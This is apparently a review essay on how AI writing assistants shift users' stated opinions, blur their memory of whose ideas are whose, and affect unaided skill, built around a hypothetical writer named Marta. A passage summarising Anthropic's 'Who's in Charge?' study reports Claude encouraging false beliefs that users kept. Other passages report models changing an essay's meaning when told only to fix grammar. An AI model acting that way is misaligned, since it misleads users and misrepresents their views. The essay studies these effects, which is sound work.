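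An ordinary assistant may also make people's writing less likely to take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. About half of the 55 used it for most of their text, and their essays were neutral 69% more often than those of people who had no chatbot. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Those who had the chatbot but used it little or not at all wrote much like people without one.

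Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that the heavy users' essays did not express their actual opinions. That may be so, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm view may have been the most likely to let it write the essay. The researchers also measured the position each essay took, not what its writer believed afterwards.

The same researchers asked three models to revise 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, sometimes even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicted the conclusion. The models had also received expert comments, like a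 teacher's, on the content of each essay, which may have led them to change more than the grammar. Still, grammar correction leaves the thinking to Marta only if the model changes nothing else, and she would have to compare the two versions to find out.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found smaller but more systematic changes. They told nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning, but the models tended to shift the posts in a particular direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Most were small models that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

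Small changes of this kind could add up when many people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, an AI shifts the opinions in people's posts slightly towards a fixed point, and people combine the shifted opinions they read with their own original opinion.

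Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The first posts then appear at 0.52. If people weight their original opinion at 20% and what they read at 80%, their opinions rise a little, their next posts start from a higher number, and the AI shifts those as well. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.56, nearly three times as far from the start as the first posts were. This assumes that people keep adjusting to what they read. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the AI's wording on the writer, so it describes a separate way for AI to influence opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers come to misjudge what the writer thinks.

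None of these studies of ordinary assistants measured whether writers' own opinions changed. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured opinion change after conversation instead of co-writing. People who discussed an issue with a standard chatbot changed their opinions by only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read fixed statements, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the margin of error extends to a difference of almost half a point, about as large as the effect that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with biased suggestions. Ordinary assistants may have little effect on their users' opinions, but this estimate is too imprecise to establish that.

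### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions within minutes of the writing task and guessed that the change was "likely transient". Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task, but not weeks after. Dolan notes that the study leaves open whether the shift persists and whether repeated use would increase it.

Either is plausible. Participants had no stake in what they wrote and no reason to return to it, and they may have thought of other arguments by the next day. They had also used the assistant only once, for a few minutes. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day encounters its leanings repeatedly, and on subjects that matter to her. If Marta sends the email about visitor numbers, her colleague will reply to that point, and she may have to defend it.

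## Why people accept a model's wording as their own view

A person can defend a point that a model wrote without believing it, as a lawyer argues for a client. But people often say that a model's wording expresses their own view, sometimes better than their own words did. They may be right, since a model can phrase a view well. They may also have misjudged what they thought, or changed their minds while reading.

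### Preferring the model's paragraph

For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, bullet points or paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit the chatbot's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then asked whether they would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain their view to someone.

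The writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases. They can't have done so just to save effort, because they had already written a paragraph. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred it, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The AI version added about 18 points of confidence when the writer's own paragraph sounded unusually unsure, but less than 3 points when it already sounded sure. Some paragraphs will have scored low by chance, which exaggerates this difference, but an AI draft is still likely to hide that Marta only half disagrees.

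Her bullet points would not help much. Averaged over 20 scales, readers' impressions changed by 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from and by 10.2 points when it had bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, they changed by 5 to 6 points. Bullet points still influence which reasons appear in a draft, but apparently they don't convey how strongly the writer holds those reasons.

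### Whether the model said it better

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers' impressions of writers less accurate, judged against what the writers had said about themselves on the same questions. Many people think better than they write. A person with firm views may write a hesitant paragraph because she can't find the words, and a model that makes her sound confident would then correct a false impression, but the finding suggests that this isn't the usual case. The AI paragraphs may still have explained people's reasons better, which ratings of this kind don't capture.

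The writers also objected to some of the changes they had approved. When asked whether they would accept AI making their political views seem more extreme, they answered 35 on average, on a scale where 50 was neutral. They were much happier for AI to make their writing clearer, with an average of 81.

Röttger and colleagues showed warnings about AI to some of a new group of 669 writers, before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One warning said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it, so the researchers conclude that people are unlikely to accept AI's wording because they don't know it exaggerates. But someone can know this and still not notice the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, so the writers may have either misjudged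 the text or knowingly accepted its faults.

The researchers also tried to change the text itself. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. They then trained two reward models, which predict how people will rate something. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme her own paragraph would seem. The system generated several paragraphs and picked the one closest to the writer's own position. This reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, but writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

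Writers liked the AI paragraphs less when the paragraphs gave a truer impression of how extreme the writers' views were. These more accurate paragraphs also sounded less clear, confident and knowledgeable, so writers may have missed those qualities and not cared about the exaggeration. Either way, when people say that a text reflects their opinion, they seem to be judging partly how good it sounds. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers therefore have little incentive to offer the more faithful version.

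A third possibility is that writers who said "this reflects my opinion better" acquired that opinion from the AI paragraph. They rated their agreement before they saw the paragraph, so the ratings can't show whether they already held the opinion. Psychologists have described several ways people come to believe words that did not start out as their view.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

According to self-perception theory, which the American psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people often work out their attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. Someone who notices that she has eaten three sandwiches may conclude that she was hungrier than she thought. Bem expected this mainly when a person's inner signals are weak or unclear. This fits Marta, who feels uneasy, can't say why, and has an email under her name about visitor numbers. Moran would say she should not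 treat the email as evidence of what she believes, but Bem claims that people often treat their own behavior this way.

An observer who knew that a model had written the sentence would not take it as good evidence of Marta's views. So self-perception should have only a small effect on her while she remembers that the model wrote it, and a larger one once she has forgotten.

People can also talk themselves into a view, an effect Tory Higgins and William Rholes called "saying is believing". In their 1978 experiment, students read about a man whose behaviour could look good or bad, then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit that person, and their own impressions and memories of the man later moved towards what they had written.

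Arguing aloud for a claim can also lead people to believe it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1954 experiment in which Janis and King had people argue for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued for the prediction were more likely to come to believe it, and were more confident, than those who did not.

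In both experiments, people produced the statements or arguments themselves. Accepting a suggested sentence should therefore affect Marta less than writing it would, and the effect should grow if she adds her own example or defends the point at a meeting. The "saying is believing" effect can't fully explain how biased suggestions change attitudes, because opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text.

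### Defending answers one never gave

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a person the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and when they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

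People also often fail to notice when their stated moral and political opinions have been changed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers to moral questions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did the same with political answers during a Swedish election campaign, and participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

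Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the new opinions last. They had 140 people at a Swedish university rate 12 political statements on a tablet, then go over four of the answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Participants could correct any answer, but they let 51.6% of the altered ones stand.

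A few minutes later, participants rated the statements again on paper. For the altered answers they had let stand, 73% of the new ratings were on the opposite side from their original opinion. A week later, 41% still were, compared with 12% for unaltered answers.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because people mostly let an altered answer stand when they had been less sure of their opinion. Counting all altered answers, including those that people corrected, gives a fairer estimate because the tablet chose at random which ones to change. On a 100-point scale, ratings of the statements with altered answers moved about 13 points further towards the false answer than ratings of the others. A week later, the difference was about 5 points.

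Explaining an answer made the effect larger. When participants let an altered answer stand, their opinion had moved about 29 points a few minutes later if they had given reasons for the answer, and about 20 points if they had only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. If Marta's colleague asks her to explain her worry about visitor numbers, explaining it could convince her more than the email did.

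*Depolarizing American voters* links such results to self-perception. After false feedback about their answers, voters saw themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. The paper proposes an explanation close to Bem's, in which people infer their reasons from the answers they supposedly gave.

Choice blindness does not always change how people intend to vote, though. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the Swedish election study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the online version, which about 3,100 people completed, participants failed to notice 55% of the altered answers. At the end, the website told them that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Only 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose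 answers were untouched, and the difference was not significant. The Swedish study had found that voting intentions changed.

Argentine voters were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously detect the deception. A simpler explanation may be that people are less sure of mild opinions than of strong ones, since the website placed the altered answers just past the midpoint of the scale. The results still suggest that people can lose track of their view on a single issue without giving up a loyalty that matters to them.

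People can also fail to notice when someone replaces the AI-written text they chose with one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choice. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other text as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Other participants gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, so they apparently remembered something about it.

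People are more likely to miss a swap between two unfamiliar chatbot answers than a change to their own opinion. All these experiments also relied on deception, whereas Marta knows that a model wrote her draft. The experiments show that people who believe a view is theirs can adopt and defend it even if they did not hold it. This finding would apply more directly to Marta if she forgot where the words came from.

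### Forgetting whose idea it was

Source memory is memory of where something came from, as distinct from memory of the thing itself. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested it in 184 people. Participants noted 40 ideas of a few words each for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Half of the ideas were their own and half came from a chatbot. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, again writing half themselves and taking half from the chatbot. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped with the wording.

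| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had an idea themselves but let AI word it, they later identified the idea's source correctly fewer than 2 times for every mistake, compared with about 12 times when they had also worded it themselves. This is an 86% drop in the odds of a correct answer. When AI had worded their idea, people credited it with the idea 36% of the time.

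Participants made the opposite mistake more often. When the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, they thought the idea was theirs 62% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the second session they saw only the sentences, and 58% said they had looked for clues in the style. They may have recognised a sentence as their own and assumed that the idea was too.

If Marta takes the worry about visitor numbers from a chatbot and puts it into her own words, she may later remember it as her own. Teachers often advise students to restate borrowed ideas in their own words. That probably helps students remember the ideas, but it may also make them forget that the ideas came from someone else.

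Participants didn't realise how poor their memory was, and overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas where they and the AI had split the work, they rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. So people can't rely on feeling certain to tell which ideas were theirs.

Forty short notes are easier to mix up than the reasons in an important email, and few people feel strongly about how to make a bus app more accessible. Someone who cares about a subject may better remember what she thought before she asked for help. She can also forget where an idea came from without believing it. But if she thinks a reason is her own, she has less cause to check it and will no longer discount it as someone else's.

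### Feeling less like the author

People who use AI often know at the time that the words aren't really theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants did not feel they owned AI-generated texts but still declared themselves the authors. They weren't necessarily confused, since politicians also put their names to speeches that others have written, which shows the audience who answers for the content.

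Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Writing was among the most common kinds of work in both cases. Participants rated how authentic they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings averaged 6.14 for the work they made alone and 4.95 for the AI-assisted one. They also recalled slightly more guilt and shame about using AI, though little of either. A second study with 250 British participants found almost the same gap in authenticity.

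These people chose when to use AI. They may have used it mostly for works they cared less about, such as a birthday rhyme for a colleague, and would have felt less authentic about those even without AI. The studies still suggest that the sense of distance can outlast the writing session, but they covered only works that people remembered making with AI, so they don't show whether the feeling lasts once people forget the help.

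One session of writing with AI is less likely to change a person's general sense of control over her life. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) had 462 Americans write career summaries for LinkedIn, with or without AI suggestions. Before and after writing, participants rated statements such as "I'm my own boss". The changes in ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, although those with AI took around half of their text from it.

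Fu and colleagues put more weight on a different result, that employed participants felt slightly more in control afterwards and unemployed ones slightly less. But both changes were under 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the comparison seems to include people who wrote without AI. The difference may arise simply because describing one's career is more pleasant for people who have a job.

These findings are compatible with those of Röttger and colleagues, because people can agree with a text without feeling that they wrote it. Marta might think an email expresses exactly her view and still feel that she didn't write it. That feeling could remind her to check whether the view is really hers, but Röttger's writers knew that AI had written the paragraph and still left it unchanged 77% of the time.

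### Messages people regretted sending

A real message has consequences that a paragraph written for an experiment does not, and some people who send an AI's words later conclude that the words were not their own.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

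One category in the research, action distortion potential, covers users who hand over actions or decisions in which their values are at stake. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages or plans. Users asked what to say to a partner or relative, accepted the answer with a word like "perfect" and came back for the next message. Anthropic stresses that the users asked for these scripts and that Claude did not push them.

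Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, former partners or family members messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately. The summary illustrates what users said with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotations.

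These people could apparently still tell the model's words from their own, but only after sending them. Some of their regret could also have come from how the messages were received. Many had led to arguments, rejection or blocking, and people have a motive to disown a message that failed. Someone whose message succeeded would be unlikely to complain, even if it misrepresented her. The study also doesn't establish how many people sent Claude's drafts and remained satisfied with them.

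Users' ratings showed a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms, but less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Still, the difference suggests that liking a message when one first reads it is a poor test of whether one will stand by it later.

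Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual cases as a lower limit, because they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. The count would also miss people who had come to believe the model's words, since they would have nothing to regret. In the conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, most users kept those beliefs. But the count could also be too high, because even a small rate of false alarms matters when true cases are so rare.

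## What people can do unaided after working with AI

Someone who regrets sending a message that a model wrote can write the next one herself if she still knows how. But she may gradually lose that skill, because she doesn't practise what she leaves to the model. Researchers have mostly tested for this loss of skill in schoolwork and programming, where they can mark the answers, and much less in writing.

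### The comparison that matters

To find out whether using AI has reduced people's ability, researchers have to test everyone without it and compare those who practised with AI to those who practised alone. The drop in people's scores when they lose access to AI doesn't measure lost ability. A student who solves nine problems out of ten with a chatbot and six without it has lost no ability if classmates who never had the chatbot also solve six.

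People's scores with AI are a poor guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on participants' scores with AI overestimated how well they did after they lost access to it.

If the AI group does worse at the end, its members may have lost a skill, may still have it but try less hard, or may have failed to learn something the other group picked up by practising. If Marta has only become less willing to struggle with a difficult email, she can still write one when enough depends on it. If she has become worse at writing them, practice may restore the skill. A new colleague who has always used a model may never have learned to write such emails.

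### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

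The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. These are the results for the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
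| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In all, the researchers excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants who were removed from the other group.

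In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on how they did on three easy problems, which everyone worked on alone at the start. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same point as the other group's AI, so that both groups lost help. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, an effect size of 0.20. The difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

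The people with AI may have missed some useful practice or put in less effort once they had to work alone. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. They skipped more problems than the others, which suggests that effort played a part, but solving every extra problem they skipped would have closed only about half of the gap in each experiment. Careless answers may account for some of the rest.

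Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers from AI in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working without it feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who rarely work unaided don't find out what they are capable of. That would be a loss of self-knowledge, but the experiments did not measure it.

In the second experiment, the loss occurred mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, close to the 77% in the group without AI. However, people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, even though they had practised alone, just like the group without AI. The different kinds of user therefore probably differed from the start in ways that didn't show up on three easy problems, and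 asking for answers may be partly a sign of low motivation.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. The researchers varied how much a request for help cost, and people asked more often when it cost less, but each person still partly chose whether to ask.

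These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterward, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning. Participants also had little reason to care about the answers, and none of them wrote anything. The reading questions come closest to what Marta does when she reads a draft, but someone else had decided the correct answer to each one.

### Learning less in the first place

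Longer studies of schoolwork also find harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand high school students (in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton). One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only traditional resources, such as the textbook.

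The ordinary chatbot raised students' marks during practice by 48%, but when they later worked without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI (for example, about 50 out of 100 instead of 60). The version that gave hints raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

These students were practising new material, so they probably hadn't forgotten mathematics they already knew. Those without AI learned more of the new material. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result for programmers who learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. There were 52 participants, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards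 and those without it 67%, an effect size of 0.74, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. PPC Land reports that programmers without AI ran into an average of three errors during the task, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors involved the same library features as the quiz, so getting stuck on them was probably good practice. The equivalent in writing might be a sentence that Marta can't finish, which shows her that she doesn't yet know what she thinks.

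*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examines whether the same effect appears outside experiments, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The 3.2 million interactions include word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them.

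Students also seem to have remembered less. On randomly chosen questions in supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% would do so after this fall. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

The researchers could not see who used AI, so they inferred its use from the timing. They argue that only AI can explain why supervised results got worse while unsupervised results on the same kinds of problem improved. The improvement is good evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline in supervised results. Students could have become worse at word problems for another reason, such as weaker reading, and used AI to hide it when unsupervised. Still, given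 the experiment in Turkey, AI is the most likely explanation for the decline.

### A skill that doctors already had

The best-known evidence that people can lose an established skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at several centres before and after they introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

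If AI caused this fall, it is serious, because doctors would be missing adenomas in about 6 of every 100 patients. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the fall. Even if AI was responsible, doctors may have become less attentive without it, rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. Spotting a growth on a screen also has little in common with working out one's reasons. The study makes it more plausible that experienced people can get worse at something they stop doing unaided, but it provides little evidence about whether this happens with writing.

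*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people talked to an AI about a series of items. They became more accurate with its help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI fell over the four weeks. No comparison group went without AI, so the decline may have happened because people got tired of the task.

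### When practising with AI improves writing

The best experiments on writing skill found that people wrote better unaided after practising with AI. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied these principles, while others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

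People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters in the test (effect size 0.38). The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment with 2,003 people, just reading a letter that the AI had rewritten helped as much as practising with the tool, so people apparently learned from a good example. When Lira and colleagues asked 150 people to predict the result of the first experiment, nearly two-thirds expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

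A language model had graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. The gain was smaller by a more practical measure, in which people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. They chose applicants who had practised with AI 54% of the time, and those who had practised alone 50% of the time.

Practising alone was also hardly better than not practising, so using AI displaced little useful practice. In Bastani's and Shen and Tamkin's experiments, by contrast, people learned a lot from their own attempts. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Readers can see most of what makes a letter clear by reading it, but, as Lira and colleagues point out, the answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't reveal how anyone got there. Marta could learn to write shorter emails by watching a model shorten hers. But a finished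 objection to the museum's plan, like a mathematics answer, doesn't show her how to find the next one.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) came closer to testing thought as well as style. It gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Immediately afterwards, those who could use it scored 7 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI. A week later, they were still 4 points ahead and wrote somewhat better essays on the same topic without AI (effect size 0.24), but neither result quite reached statistical significance. In the July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes reported that essay quality changed little, which is another reason not to rely much on the essay result.

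Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. However, this second group was only 9% of the AI users, about six people, and they had chosen to use AI this way. The time limit matters too. Students with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, they might have stopped early, as Bergh and Vassar's programming students did.

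Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI helped, with an effect size of 0.19, so working with AI doesn't always leave people less able. But many of these experiments used chatbots adapted for teaching, so we can't infer from the average what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot to get a task done.

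Two studies of legal work also found gains. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which those who had used AI to summarise legal sources later wrote a better analysis without it. But the analysis built on the summaries, so the students may have done better because they had better notes, not because they reasoned better. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved later unaided work by senior lawyers but not by junior ones. Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included training in using AI for drafting, which may have contributed. Senior lawyers may also have learned more from the AI's drafts because they could tell which parts were good.

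These experiments provide fairly good evidence that people can learn to write better from AI, at least for a day or a week. But participants rewrote strangers' letters, explained carbon capture or argued for a client, and none had to work out a view of their own. The experiments therefore don't show whether people become better or worse at figuring out what they think.

### A semester of reflective essays

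Teachers have started to use AI in assignments that ask students to reflect on their own experience. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed 2,988 cases, from 283 Estonian students, in which a student wrote a reflective essay, asked an AI for feedback and judged how useful it was. The students found most of the feedback helpful. About a tenth of their judgments were negative, and these became more common towards the end of the semester.

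Karjus and colleagues describe AI feedback as a quick source of writing advice but "not a self-contained route to better reflection". Their study had no comparison group writing without the feedback, so it can't establish how the feedback affected students' ability to reflect. Students may have grown tired of the feedback because they had learned what it had to offer, which would be a good sign.

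*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that students' critical thinking improved more when their teachers had them leave the simpler parts of writing to AI and spend their effort on analysis and revision. But these students were following lessons designed to make them think, and few people have that kind of guidance when they use AI to answer an email.

### Confidence in one's own writing

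Even if people can still write unaided, they may stop believing that they can. Belief in one's ability to do a task, which psychologists call self-efficacy, affects whether people attempt it and how long they persist.

In *Authorship Drift* (Park, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with a language model. After each exchange, they rated how confident they were that they could do the task on their own and how much they trusted the model. Over the session, their confidence tended to fall and their trust tended to rise. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly. Those whose confidence fell and then recovered asked for feedback more often, and those whose confidence stayed stable felt a much stronger sense of authorship.

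Seeing a model rewrite her paragraph might make a writer doubt herself, but a writer who already doubts herself is more likely to ask for the rewrite. There was also no comparison group that wrote without AI, and people may lose confidence halfway through any difficult essay.

*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that compared different kinds of help over two essays. All five students who came up with their own ideas but used AI to word their essays became less confident. The two who got ideas from AI and did their own writing became more confident on average. The study had only 13 students in total, so these results are at most a reason to run a larger one. Song and colleagues suggest that the five may have compared their own sentences with the AI's and felt inferior. They also cite a 2023 study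 by Pellas, in which students who used AI writing platforms gained more confidence than those who used ordinary digital storytelling tools.

The pilot's questionnaire asked students about the essay they had just written, for example whether they had used evidence effectively. A student who wrote with AI could truthfully say yes and still be unable to do it alone. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. In Lira's first experiment, people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, but rated their own writing no higher. A fall in confidence may only mean that a person has seen better writing than their own and judged the difference correctly, though it does harm if they then stop trying to word difficult things themselves.

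### Why surveys can't settle it

News reports about AI and thinking often rely on surveys. In a 2025 study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, those who used AI tools more scored lower on measures of critical thinking, and the link was strongest among younger people. Alam, who summarises the study, also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. In that survey, people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it.

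Heavy use of AI might weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike or struggle with careful thinking have more reason to use AI. Something else may also influence both. For example, people under constant time pressure might use AI more, and might do worse on a reasoning test because they are tired.

Gerlich also found that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link between AI use and critical thinking. But the three measures would be correlated in much the same way whether AI use leads to offloading that weakens thinking, or weak critical thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI. Researchers who measure everything once can't tell which change came first. To find out, they would have to follow the same people over time, and preferably decide at random who uses AI.

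### What nobody seems to have tested over months

No published trial has randomly assigned people to let AI word their opinions and feelings for several months, then tested how well they understand what they think and feel without its help. The essay study by Kosmyna and colleagues lasted four months but involved only a few sessions, and it measured brain activity and memory for the text. The studies of biased writing assistants measured participants' opinions but not their ability to form them.

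Self-knowledge is harder to measure than mathematical skill because there is no answer key, but researchers can check some of what people believe about themselves. They could ask people to predict how they will feel about a decision, then ask how they actually feel a month after making it, much as Wilson and his colleagues telephoned people about their posters. They could also ask people why they hold an opinion, change the facts behind one of the reasons and see whether the opinion changes. Someone who says she opposes the closures because of the school groups should object less once the schools have moved their visits.

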